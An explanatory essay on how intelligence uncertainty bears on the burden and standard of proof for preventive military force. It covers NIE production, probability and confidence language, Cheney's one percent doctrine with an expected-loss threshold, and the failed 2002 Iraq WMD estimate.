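# Intelligence uncertainty and the burden of proof for preventive force

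## Preventive force, intelligence estimates and the two questions of proof

Preventive force is an attack meant to stop a threat that may arise later, when the rival is neither attacking nor about to attack. Israel used it against an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the United States and its allies used it in 2003 when they invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out to be largely absent. The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 reopened the argument over when it is justified. Because the harm lies in the future, the case for such an attack rests on the attacker's intelligence estimates, which may be wrong. How strong must the evidence be before a state may act on it, and which state must produce it, the one that fears the threat or the one accused of posing it? Courts have long dealt with both questions, and most of the vocabulary used to discuss them comes from the courts.

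### Prevention and preemption

Preemption is an attack on an enemy that the attacker believes is about to strike. The standard example is the Six-Day War of 1967, when Israel expected a coordinated assault by its neighbours, attacked Egypt and then Syria first, and wrecked the Arab air forces. The standard example of prevention is Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, the Iraqi reactor, when the feared nuclear attack was years away, if it was coming at all. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, distinguishes the two by motive: a preempting state wants to strike first rather than second, while a preventing state wants to fight sooner rather than later.

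A preemptive attack differs from a preventive war in that the rival's attack is imminent, or about to happen. The Pentagon's definitions, which RAND quotes, also require different levels of proof. A preemptive attack must rest on "incontrovertible evidence" that an enemy attack is imminent, while a preventive war needs only "the belief" that conflict is inevitable and that delay would be riskier.

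International law generally accepts true preemption as self-defence and usually rejects prevention, so governments have a reason to prefer the word "preemption". The Bush administration's 2002 National Security Strategy used the word for strikes on threats that were not imminent. In March 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the US attack on Iran as an answer to an imminent threat, saying that Israel was about to strike Iran and that Iran would then hit American forces. A critic in Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026) replied that this doubles the uncertainty, since neither Israel's attack nor Iran's response was certain. Other defenders of the attack, such as Aviva Klompas in an op-ed cited in Lawfire's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026), argue that it did not need an immediate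 threat.

Genuine preemption is rare. The political scientist Dan Reiter counted three preemptive wars since 1815, according to RAND. Some cases fall between preemption and prevention, as when a threat is distant but the chance to stop it will soon be gone. Nearly every dispute about evidence discussed below concerns prevention.

### What a preventing state has to forecast

For a state that fears an imminent attack, the hard problem is judging the intent behind forces that already exist, since troops on the border may be a bluff or a precaution. If the feared attack is ten years away, the forces do not yet exist, and RAND concludes that the intelligence problem becomes one "primarily of prediction".

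The rival's future capability is the easier part to estimate, but forecasts of it can also be wrong. In 1914, German leaders overestimated Russia's industrial growth and thought it would soon make Russia too strong to defeat, which helped persuade them to fight early.

Intent, meaning what the rival has decided or wishes to do, is harder. Beliefs about it tend to rest on general ideas about a type of regime or leader, RAND observes, rather than on knowledge of any plan. There may be no plan to discover. A government that has not made up its mind has no secret for a spy to steal, so part of the doubt would survive perfect collection. Nor does capability settle the matter. Steinberg (2005), in *Preventive Force in US National Security Strategy*, points out that Washington calls its own nuclear weapons a deterrent while it regards the same weapons in some other hands as a threat. (James Steinberg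 had been deputy national security adviser under President Clinton.)

The attacker must also estimate what would happen if it did not attack. South Africa, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up their nuclear weapons, and Argentina and Brazil abandoned programmes at an early stage. Steinberg cites all six as evidence that such dangers can end without force.

The chance that preventive force would avert a real harm is the product of these forecasts. Suppose analysts put the chance that a rival will be able to build a weapon at 70%, the chance that it would then use the weapon for attack or blackmail at 50%, and the chance that only force would prevent this at 60%, with each figure assuming the earlier steps. The product is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21%, although no single step seemed far-fetched. Some advocates of prevention would drop the second figure. Steinberg reports their view that mere possession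 can be intolerable because it emboldens the owner or pushes its neighbours to arm. Without that figure, the product is 42%. Much of the disagreement over whether evidence suffices is therefore about what needs to be proved.

### How agencies make an estimate

Collectors supply intercepted communications, satellite images and reports from human sources. Analysts judge what this material means, and they have to fill the gaps with assumptions. In the United States the most authoritative intelligence product is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agencies' joint written judgment on a question. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013), a study of the 2007 estimate on Iran, describes how an NIE is produced.

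A senior official, Congress or the National Intelligence Council, which runs the process, requests the estimate. One of the council's officers writes terms of reference, which set the questions and the timetable, and sends them to the agencies for comment. An analyst, often on loan from the CIA, writes the draft. Each agency reviews the draft separately, and then the agencies' representatives go through it together line by line. For the Iran estimate, this took several rounds of several days each. The representatives assign a level of confidence to each main judgment. The agencies that collected the reports assess the reliability of their own sources, a check the council began to require after the failed 2002 estimate on Iraq. Finally, the heads of the agencies approve the text as a board. The process normally takes at least several months.

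Where agencies still disagree, the estimate records the dissent. According to the 2007 estimate, Iran would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb between 2010 and 2015, but the State Department's intelligence bureau thought this unlikely before 2013. The three-year difference between the earliest dates matters to a leader deciding whether this is the last chance to attack.

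### "Probably" and "with high confidence"

An estimate states doubt in two ways, and readers constantly run them together. Words such as "probably" give the likelihood of an event. The rules are in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US agencies. It ties each phrase to a range:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
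| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probably | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The scale excludes 0% and 100%. Some common phrases fall outside it and are easy to misunderstand. In the 2007 estimate, analysts used "we cannot rule out" for an event they thought unlikely or remote but serious enough to mention, and "might" when they could not judge the likelihood.

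A confidence level describes the grounds for a judgment. High confidence generally means good sources or a question that permits a solid answer. Moderate confidence means credible sources without enough corroboration, and low confidence means information that is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated. In an example from the National Intelligence University (2024), analysts judge with moderate confidence that one fictional country, Sylvania, will probably invade another, Freedonia, tomorrow. "Probably" expresses how likely the invasion is, while "moderate confidence" describes how good the analysts' basis is for that estimate.

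Suppose two intelligence teams each estimate a 65% chance of invasion. One has intercepted orders, photographs of the columns and a source whose earlier reports proved reliable. The other has a single informant whom nobody has checked. One more report will barely change the first team's estimate, but it could move the second team's to 20% or 90%. A leader who can wait a month therefore has more to gain from waiting in the second case, though the probability is the same in both. Confidence in an estimate can also be high when the probability is 50%, as it is for a coin that has been tested and found fair.

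The likelihood and confidence scales are not fully independent. The university calls it nonsensical to say that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade and to add that confidence is low, because near-certainty needs good evidence. Less extreme combinations do occur, as when the 2007 estimate assessed "with low confidence" that Iran "probably" had imported some weapons-usable nuclear material, which amounts to saying "more likely than not, on poor evidence". The 2015 directive now forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence, but the university's paper, written in 2019 and released five years later, reported that agencies still defined confidence differently and that both analysts and their readers remained confused. A politician who announces that the agencies have "high confidence" in a threat has not said how likely the threat is.

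### Burden and standard of proof

The agencies say that their judgments are not proof. Someone else has to decide whether those judgments are enough to justify preventive force, and that decision has two parts, as it does in a trial.

The burden of proof determines which side must make its case, and therefore which side loses if the evidence is unclear. The standard of proof determines how strong that case must be. In a criminal trial, the prosecution carries the burden and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In an ordinary civil trial, such as one over a debt or an injury, the accuser also carries the burden but only has to show that its account is more likely true than not. A jury that thinks a man is 70% likely to have started a fire should therefore acquit him of arson in a criminal trial, but may still order him to pay for the house in a civil one. If the evidence in the civil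 trial were exactly balanced, the owner of the house would lose because she carries the burden. If the law instead required the man to prove that he did not start the fire, he would lose on the same evidence.

Levi (2004), in *Uncertainty and WMD*, asked the equivalent question about weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, biological and chemical arms): should the suspect state have to prove its innocence, or the outside world its guilt? He also asked whether to treat a state that obstructs inspectors as if it were hiding weapons, and whether the standard should vary with the kind of state under suspicion. Levi thought better intelligence would not remove these questions, because even flawless work on Iraq would have left the picture uncertain. The difficulty of reading a state's intent suggests that he is right. If so, the evidence will often stay unclear, and the burden of proof will then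 decide the outcome.

The comparison with a court fails in two ways. A court is independent of the accuser, whereas a state that attacks on its own authority judges its own case. Courts also mostly try people for what they have done, but a state that uses preventive force has to show that a whole country is dangerous. Steinberg runs into the same difficulty when he discusses the detention of suspected terrorists, where the state has to show that someone is dangerous rather than that he committed a particular act.

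### The four outcomes

A state that suspects a future threat can attack or wait, and the threat may or may not be real. "Real" means that the rival would have done the feared harm if nobody had attacked.

| | Threat real | Threat not real |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | The attack removes or delays the threat, at the price of using force | False positive: a needless attack |
| **Wait** | False negative: the threat arrives | No attack and no harm |

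A state that waits usually learns eventually whether the threat was real, but a state that attacks often never does, because the attack prevents the events that would have shown it. Iraq after 2003 is unusual because the invaders occupied the country and could search it.

No rule for deciding can drive both errors down while the evidence stays the same. Take an invented set of 100 suspected weapons programmes, of which 20 are real threats and 80 are harmless. An agency sorts them by the strength of the evidence:

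| Evidence | Real | Harmless | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 12 | 4 | 75% |
| Middling | 6 | 20 | 23% |
| Weak | 2 | 56 | 3% |

If the state attacks only on strong evidence, it stops 12 threats, misses 8 and makes 4 needless attacks. If it also attacks on middling evidence, it misses only 2 threats but makes 24 needless attacks. Only better evidence can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. If new sources moved 3 of the real threats from "middling" to "strong", the stricter rule would miss 5 threats instead of 8 and cause no extra needless attacks.

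Which rule is better depends on how bad each error is. The balance between those harms sets the action threshold, the probability above which attacking has a better expected outcome than waiting. RAND notes that when there is an even chance that an enemy is determined to attack, striking first is as likely to make matters worse as to make them better. Setting the threshold also requires knowing how much worse or better.

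### Waiting too long, or fighting for nothing

President Bush made the case for a low standard of proof at West Point in June 2002, telling cadets that a country that waits for threats to materialise fully "will have waited too long". His National Security Strategy added that the greater the threat, the greater the risk of inaction, even when the time and place of the enemy's attack remain uncertain. The argument is strongest when proof of an impending attack would come too late or not at all. A government could secretly give a weapon to terrorists, in which case its possession of the weapon would be the last thing outsiders could observe. Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 had such a short flight time that once an attack was imminent, it might have been too late to respond.

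Those who want a high standard reply that every state can reason this way about its rivals. If suspicion is enough to justify force, more political disputes will turn into wars, and Steinberg cites the competing mobilisations of 1914 as a warning. He adds that the intelligence may be faulty, as it was over Iraq, and that most hostile governments value their own survival enough to be deterred. Frightened states may also speed up their weapons programmes to become too dangerous to attack. Steinberg takes a middle position, accepting that some threats must be dealt with before they are imminent but reserving unilateral preventive force for extreme cases.

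Whether a state should wait for more evidence depends largely on whether it will still be able to attack later. If a strike next year would work as well as one today, the state loses little by waiting and can gather more evidence. If the rival is about to move its programme out of reach, the state must decide on the evidence it has. Attacks make this second situation more common. RAND reports that after the attack on Osirak, Iraq took great care to make its weapons programmes less vulnerable to another raid. Measures that hide a programme from bombers also hide it from analysts.

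## The one percent doctrine: how likely must a threat be?

President Bush warned at West Point against waiting too long, but he did not say how likely a disaster must be before a state should act. Vice President Dick Cheney had named a figure in a closed meeting seven months earlier, according to the journalist Ron Suskind, whose book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) made the figure famous.

### The briefing of November 2001

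Two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, CIA director George Tenet briefed Cheney and national security adviser Condoleezza Rice in the White House Situation Room. Officials feared a second wave of attacks. According to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, Osama bin Laden had told a Pakistani journalist on 8 November that al-Qaeda held nuclear and chemical weapons as a deterrent, but had declined to say where it got them.

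Tenet's news was more specific. Shortly before the September attacks, bin Laden and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, in Kandahar. Mahmood had helped found the Islamic organisation Ummah Tameer-e-Nau (UTN). A Libyan informant had also told the CIA that UTN had approached Libya about helping it build nuclear weapons, as the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2008) recounts in the *London Review of Books*.

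Cheney called this a "low-probability, high-impact event", according to TIME's introduction to *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway* (2006), an excerpt from Suskind's book. He went on to say that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build or develop a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ...", in a passage Suskind read out in a PBS NewsHour interview, *The One Percent Doctrine*. Cheney added: "It's not about our analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence." A preponderance of evidence is the standard of proof in American civil cases. It is lower than the criminal standard, but Cheney still treated it as too demanding.

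The meeting in Kandahar is fairly well attested, but the writers who quote Cheney's sentence take it from Suskind, who was not in the room. Commonweal's reviewer noticed that Suskind shows events through Tenet's eyes, and the Publishers Weekly reviewer of *The One Percent Doctrine* thought his sympathies plain, with Tenet cast as a "tragic fall guy". People on the CIA's side of the later quarrel over Iraq had a motive to remember the vice president as reckless. Tenet's memoir supports the campfire story, according to *Al Qaeda desperate to acquire N-bomb*, a report on the memoir in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Small details vary between versions. In the PBS transcript, for instance, the man beside bin Laden is "Zarqawi", a different militant.

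### What the scientists had done

Pakistan first questioned seven members of UTN's board politely, because they were men of standing. Tenet then flew to Islamabad to press President Musharraf. Tenet describes what followed in his memoir, *At the Center of the Storm* (2007). American experts helped give the scientists polygraph tests, and several eventually confessed. Mahmood confirmed the meeting and produced a rough, hand-drawn bomb design that he had shared with al-Qaeda's leaders. He had told bin Laden that the hardest part was getting fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Bin Laden asked what would happen if al-Qaeda already had it. Mahmood said he could not tell whether the question was hypothetical. Another al-Qaeda leader showed the visitors a canister that may have held something radioactive.

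On 20 December 2001 President Bush put UTN, Mahmood and a colleague, Chaudhri Abdul Majeed, on the list of supporters of terrorism, according to ExportControls.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*. After months of chasing leads, Tenet concluded that the agencies had apparently broken up the group at an early stage. He described the search as trying "to prove a negative, as best as one can do so".

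Cheney's 1% covered several claims that turned out very differently. Pakistani scientists had given al-Qaeda some help, so 1% would have been far too low for that claim. But a sketch is far from a working weapon, and the chance of a nuclear attack also depended on whether al-Qaeda could get the material, build a device that worked and deliver it. Mahmood's help did little to settle any of those questions.

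The response was also milder than the doctrine's reputation suggests. The United States sent its CIA director, some polygraph operators and a list of questions to Pakistan, and did not bomb the country. Around the same time, the government heard unsubstantiated rumours of a small nuclear device bound for New York, and the Department of Energy quietly sent detection equipment to the city. A government can search for an unlikely threat without doing much harm if the threat turns out not to exist.

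### The action threshold

Four quantities determine the threshold for action. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *L* the loss if the threat is real and nobody averts it, *C* the loss caused by using force, and *e* the chance that force averts *L*. *L* and *C* need a common unit. The examples below use deaths, although a real decision would involve much else.

If the state waits, its expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it attacks, it pays *C* whatever happens, and it still suffers *L* if the threat is real and the attack fails. Its expected loss is then *C* + *p* × (1 − *e*) × *L*. Attacking is better when

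*C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* < *pL*

Subtracting *p*(1 − *e*)*L* from both sides leaves *C* < *p* × *e* × *L*. In words, the cost of force must be smaller than the loss it can be expected to prevent. Dividing by *e* × *L* gives the threshold:

*p\** = *C* / (*e* × *L*)

In a hypothetical case, a war would kill 200,000 people, the feared attack would kill 1,000,000, and the war has an even chance of averting it. The break-even probability *p\** is then 200,000 / (0.5 × 1,000,000), or 40%. If the threat has only a 1% chance of being real, the war would save an expected 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 5,000 lives while killing 200,000 people. For a 1% chance to justify that war, the feared attack would have to kill 40 million.

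The threshold moves a long way when the inputs change. All the figures in this table are invented too:

| Action | C | L | e | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The war above | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 40% |
| The same war, feared loss halved | 200,000 | 500,000 | 0.5 | 80% |
| The same war, much less likely to work | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 200% |
| The same war, feared loss 40 times larger | 200,000 | 40,000,000 | 0.5 | 1% |
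| A single air raid | 500 | 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.1% |

A threshold of 200% means that the war would be a mistake even if the threat were certain, because it would kill more people than it can be expected to save. The raid's threshold is below Cheney's 1%, provided that nobody retaliates and the raid does no harm beyond the 500 deaths.

The formula compares attacking now with never attacking, but a state that can wait and learn more should usually demand a higher probability before it attacks. Suppose that in the first case *p* is 50%, above the threshold. Attacking now saves 250,000 lives on average and costs 200,000, a net gain of 50,000. But if a year's delay would reveal whether the threat is real, and the attack would work as well then, the state could wait and fight only if necessary. Its expected gain would be 0.5 × (500,000 − 200,000), or 150,000. Waiting is better unless the delay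 cuts the attack's chance of success from 50% to below 30%, assuming the enemy does not strike in the meantime. Bush's complaint about waiting too long applies when the delay does more damage than that.

### What is right in the rule and what is wrong

Part of Cheney's reasoning passes this test. A small probability of an enormous loss can justify an action with serious drawbacks. The mathematician John Allen Paulos (2006), in *Cheney's One Percent Doctrine*, points out that doctors routinely vaccinate people against diseases that they have much less than a 1% chance of catching, because the injection does little harm compared with the disease. But in his other example, a doctor who gave chemotherapy to every patient with a 1% chance of cancer would do great harm. The odds of disease are similarly low in both cases, but chemotherapy is far more harmful than a vaccine.

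The error is treating 1% "as a certainty". In the invented war, a 1% threat justifies losing up to 5,000 lives and a certain threat up to 500,000, so treating the first as the second multiplies its weight by 100. It also removes any ranking of threats. An official must respond the same way to a 1% threat and a 60% threat, though soldiers, money and attention are limited. Waldron compares American homeland security under the rule to a man who has no filter and "just had to race off in every direction at once". Troops filled Grand Central Station at various times in 2003, he writes, partly because officials suspected that al-Qaeda was hiding messages inside images sent over the internet, a suspicion that came to very little.

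If a state attacks 100 suspected rivals, each with a 1% chance of being a real threat, on average one attack hits a real threat and 99 are false positives. With the numbers used above, the 100 wars kill 20 million people and save half a million. The rule would do no better with the earlier hypothetical set of 100 weapons programmes. Even in the group with weak evidence, 3% of the programmes were real threats, so the state would attack all 100, including the 80 harmless ones.

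On the US agencies' scale, even "almost no chance" starts at 1%, so any threat that an analyst places on the scale would meet Cheney's test. Also, nobody can reliably tell a 1% threat from a 0.1% threat when the evidence is a report of a conversation by a campfire. At 0.1%, the feared attack in the invented case would have to kill 400 million people before war made sense.

Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* reads the rule as a licence to ignore unwanted analysis. Nearly everything has a 1% chance of happening, so a government with that threshold can act whenever it likes, and the Bush administration plainly did not treat every such threat as certain. If that is right, something other than probability decided which threats got the full response. In The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors*, Suskind similarly describes the rule as separating analysis from action and making "mere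 suspicion" enough to act on.

Cheney may have meant something narrower, since he was talking about a particular lead. It is sensible to investigate a lead as if it were certain when doing so takes few resources, but treating leads as certain is a poor rule for deciding when to go to war.

### Precaution, and the dangers it creates

Environmental law has a version of the same idea in the precautionary principle. Its basic form holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for failing to act against serious or irreversible harm, and governments endorsed a version of it in the Rio Declaration of 1992. A stronger form also shifts the burden of proof, so that a company must show that its product is safe before selling it. In *Precaution Against Terrorism*, Stern and Wiener (2006) argue that the Bush administration had adopted the precautionary principle for national security. They were writing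 about the National Security Strategy of September 2002 rather than Cheney's remark, though the reasoning is similar.

They compare Bush's West Point speech with a remark made the same year by the European environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, that someone who smells smoke does not wait until the house is burning down. Each side favored precaution on one issue and asked for more evidence on the other. Bush cited incomplete science as a reason to stay out of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and his chief regulator called the precautionary principle a "mythical concept, perhaps like a unicorn". Joschka Fischer, the German foreign minister and a leading Green, asked the Americans for new facts and a threat assessment before any war in Iraq, although European Greens usually objected when industry made such demands.

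The French economist Olivier Godard disputed the comparison with the precautionary principle. In his view, serious versions of the principle, such as the European Commission's of 2000, require scientific assessment and a response proportionate to the risk, and the invasion of Iraq had neither. Stern and Wiener accept that such versions exist but argue that the American strategy matches the more aggressive ones. The basic principle is compatible with a threshold *p\** well below certainty. Cheney's rule goes further and makes the probability irrelevant once it passes 1%.

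Stern and Wiener do not reject precaution. They calculate that a 1% annual chance of an attack killing 500,000 people amounts to an expected 5,000 deaths a year, a large toll. They would add a "catastrophe premium" because people mind one disaster more than the same number of deaths scattered over time. (A war is also a disaster, so the premium would have to apply to *C* as well.) But they object that force creates new dangers, which they call countervailing risks, and that a government preoccupied with the worst case tends to leave them out.

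The risks they list for a preventive war include new recruits for terrorist groups, an army too busy to deal with a worse threat, and a precedent that encourages frightened states to strike first. After a false alarm, allies may also not believe a true one. The most awkward risk is that an invasion may scatter the weapons it was meant to seize, as scientists and materials disappear in the chaos. This danger grows with the accuracy of the intelligence, because weapons can be scattered only if they exist.

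These dangers belong in *C*. Suppose the invented war carries a 10% chance of setting off a separate disaster that kills another 1,000,000 people. That adds 100,000 expected deaths to *C* and raises the threshold from 40% to 60%. Stern and Wiener would also count side benefits, such as the end of a murderous regime, which lower the threshold. They argue that it is a mistake to consider only whether the threat is real. A real threat does not justify an attack that would make matters worse, and an uncertain threat can justify one that is effective and does little harm.

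The cost of force is at least as hard to forecast as the threat. Before the invasion of Iraq, the economists Davis, Murphy and Topel forecast about 35,000 deaths from the war over thirty years. Wallsten and Kosec later estimated 32,000 in the first two to three years. An error like that in *C* can make the threshold wrong by a factor of ten, even if the estimate of the threat is perfect.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar objection in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), the book Waldron was reviewing. He classes Cheney's doctrine among precautionary principles and faults it for ignoring the harm the response can cause. He uses the term "substitute risks" for hazards that a government creates or worsens by acting against another hazard. For example, a ban on genetically modified rice might prevent an ecological disaster but leave people hungry. He argues that if governments take responsibility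 for preventing catastrophes, they must also answer for those their efforts cause. Sunstein prefers a cost-benefit analysis of all the outcomes to a rule that focuses on the worst one.

### Who does the weighing

Waldron agrees with much of this but thinks Sunstein neglects who bears the burdens. His main example is climate change, where Americans would pay for cutting emissions and people elsewhere would suffer most from the warming. The problem is at least as serious for preventive war. Suppose that 190,000 of the 200,000 people killed in the invented war live in the country under attack. A government that counts only its own 10,000 dead gets a threshold of 2%, while one that counts all the dead gets 40%, even if they agree on every fact.

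His other objection concerns acts that most people think are nearly always wrong. Some opponents of torture make an exception for the "ticking bomb" case, in which a prisoner certainly knows where a nuclear device is and will talk only under torture. Such cases hardly ever occur, partly because nobody has that kind of certainty. Cheney's rule would treat a slight chance that there is a bomb and that the prisoner knows about it as a certainty, so the exception would cover almost any prisoner. The traditional permission to strike first in the face of an imminent attack would expand in the same way if a state could treat a 1% chance of such an attack as the attack itself.

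Stern and Wiener propose an office to check the calculation before a government acts. Since 1981 a small White House unit, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, has reviewed the costs and benefits of major health and environmental regulations, and it can send a weak proposal back to its agency. Stern and Wiener found no sign of an equivalent for military and counterterrorism measures. The new reviewers could sit in the National Security Council, which advises the president, or in the office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the UN Security Council could have expert staff to do this too. The reviewers would not have to publish their reviews.

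A review could delay action. Stern and Wiener reply that governments can analyse likely scenarios in advance and shorten the review when a threat is urgent. There was time for a review before the invasion of Iraq, since the Bush and Blair governments spent months on diplomacy first. Stern and Wiener concede that a government should not commit itself to following the result, because an enemy could work out what the analysts would tolerate and exploit it.

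Such an office would help more with the formula's estimates of a war's costs and risks than with its estimate of the threat's probability. Reviewers could ask what an occupation would cost and whether an attack would scatter the weapons, questions that a department eager for war has little reason to raise. But they would still take the probability of the threat largely from the intelligence agencies, and if that estimate were badly wrong, a careful review could approve a bad war. Stern and Wiener admit that the Iraq war might have passed the test in 2003 even with a low probability of Iraqi weapons, given forecasts of a cheap war, though they doubt that honest forecasts would have been so low. The reviewers would also work for the president, so the state would still be judging its own case, even though they would be independent of the Pentagon.

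John Yoo, a lawyer in Bush's Justice Department, proposed interpreting the right of self-defence as a similar test, which weighs the probability and scale of an attack against the effectiveness and cost of preventing it. These are the four quantities in the threshold, so even a prominent defender of preventive attacks did not need to treat a one percent chance as a certainty, as Cheney did.

### The case for acting on small chances

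Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a CIA officer whom Tenet sent abroad to pursue nuclear leads, makes the best case for taking unlikely threats seriously. In *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (2010), he observes that the 11 September plot would itself have seemed implausible beforehand, because it needed several simultaneous hijackings and an untried kind of weapon. He thinks terrorism analysts tend to assume that a lack of information means there is no threat. Al-Qaeda kept its work on the most destructive weapons within a small circle, so outsiders should not have expected much evidence even if the work was going well.

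There was also some evidence that the hardest step was possible. In the summer of 2003 officials arrested a smuggler crossing from Georgia into Armenia with highly enriched uranium, though far too little for a bomb. American intelligence has also often underestimated how advanced weapons programmes were. The political scientist Peter Feaver, whom Stern and Wiener cite, listed eleven cases, from the Soviet Union in 1949 to Libya in 2003. Deterrence is also less reliable against a group that expects its members to die and has no territory to threaten. On this argument, if the estimate of *p* is likely to be too low and *L* is vast, a prudent leader should act well before the analysts are persuaded.

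This argument deserves more weight than Cheney's critics usually give it, but it has limits. A list of missed programmes cannot show how often analysts raise false alarms. In June 2003 the US government told a UN committee that there was a "high probability" of an attempted al-Qaeda attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within two years. No such attack came. Mowatt-Larssen leaves open whether the warning was hyped, mistaken or about a real threat that somebody stopped. After a disaster, analysts also face pressure to overstate threats. Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli general, wrote that after the 1973 war took Israel by surprise, its analysts learned to give bleak assessments, because nobody punishes an analyst for predicting a disaster that doesn't happen.

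The required probability also depends on the size of the feared loss. President Obama spoke of a terrorist weapon killing tens of thousands, perhaps hundreds of thousands, of people. If the feared attack would kill 500,000, the hypothetical war requires an 80% probability of that attack, while a raid that kills 500 requires 0.2%. The fear of nuclear terrorism therefore supports searches, arrests and possibly raids on very weak evidence, but it supports invasions much less.

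The formula becomes hard to use when the feared loss is extreme. If that loss is the death of all eight billion people alive, the threshold for the invented war falls to 0.005%, or one chance in 20,000, and almost any suspicion would meet it. The same difficulty arises when people fear that a rival's AI project could end in human extinction. But the war could also cause extinction, for example by escalating into a nuclear exchange. If the chance of that were just 0.1%, the war's expected cost would rise by eight million deaths and the threshold would rise about fortyfold, to 0.2%. A leader who acts on remote chances of catastrophe has to include the ones the attack would create, and no intelligence agency can estimate either with much accuracy.

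## Iraq 2002: an estimate of capability that was wrong

In September 2002, while Congress debated a war, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. The agencies had never written one devoted to the subject, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's 2004 report. They had about three weeks instead of the usual several months, so their representatives debated and settled the draft in one long session. The National Intelligence Council issued the estimate on 1 October.

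After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched suspected sites, questioned Iraqi scientists and read captured documents. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb compared the results with the estimate and concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons (Belfer Center, *Iraq WMD Commission*, 2005). The claims in this table come from the declassified part of the National Intelligence Council's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), and the findings come from the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the Silberman–Robb report.

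| Claim | Confidence | Main evidence | Post-war finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade | Moderate | Aluminium tubes | The programme ended in 1991 and the ability to restart it decayed |
| Iraq had biological weapons and mobile laboratories to make more | High | One informant | No mobile laboratories; Iraq had apparently destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992 |
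| Iraq had chemical weapons, probably 100 to 500 tonnes, and was making more | High that it had them | Satellite images of trucks | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stocks in 1991; no credible sign of new production |
| Iraq had missiles that exceeded the UN's range limit | High | Flight tests | Correct |

### The aluminium tubes

At the end of 2000, US intelligence agencies still saw no sign that Iraq had taken major steps to rebuild the nuclear programme it had run before the 1991 Gulf War. In March 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium alloy tubes. The CIA concluded that these were most likely rotors, the spinning parts of centrifuges. Centrifuges spin uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the type of uranium that a bomb needs. The CIA pointed to the alloy, the price and the tight tolerances, which allowed the tubes to vary very little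 in size.

The Department of Energy, which has the government's main expertise on nuclear matters, disagreed. Its specialists thought the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick to work well in centrifuges. Iraq could have used them, but it would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges to make enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year, and the department doubted that any country would choose that route. It thought the tubes were more likely meant for artillery rockets. In 1996 Iraq had told international inspectors about an 81-millimetre rocket whose tubes were made of the same alloy and had exactly the same dimensions.

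The CIA drew support from the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, whose rocket specialists thought the tubes were "highly unlikely" to be for rockets. The center's two main rocket analysts later said that they did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket at the time. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. The price was also unremarkable. The agencies saw the price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign that the purchase was a high priority, but an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for a tube without the tight tolerances.

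The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted the Energy Department's view of the tubes and saw, at most, a limited nuclear effort. Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding the programme, citing attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, efforts to keep nuclear staff together and reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. The CIA would not have reached the same conclusion without the tubes. Neither agency would have been convinced by the other's reasons, but because they agreed on the conclusion, the estimate could record it as the view of "most agencies".

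The agencies had only moderate confidence in the nuclear conclusion, but high confidence in a broader statement that Iraq was continuing and in some areas expanding its "chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programs". A hurried reader could easily mistake the nuclear conclusion for a firm one.

The reports about African uranium depended on forged documents. The American embassy in Rome obtained copies in October 2002, and State Department analysts soon doubted them. The CIA did not examine them properly for months. When the International Atomic Energy Agency received copies, it recognised the forgery at once. One document described a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", a date that fell on a Friday.

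The Iraq Survey Group judged that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes, but it had to work out why a simple rocket needed such exact ones. Iraq's rockets were inaccurate, and the official in charge of military industry demanded quick results. His engineers feared him and had no time to find the real cause of the inaccuracy, so they tightened the specifications and hoped that would help, which nobody in Washington could easily have guessed.

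### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

Until 2000, US intelligence agencies wrote that Iraq could have biological weapons. By October 2002 they wrote that it "has" them, largely because of an Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had sought asylum abroad. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's human intelligence service circulated almost 100 of his reports about laboratories mounted on vehicles, which could move to avoid inspectors.

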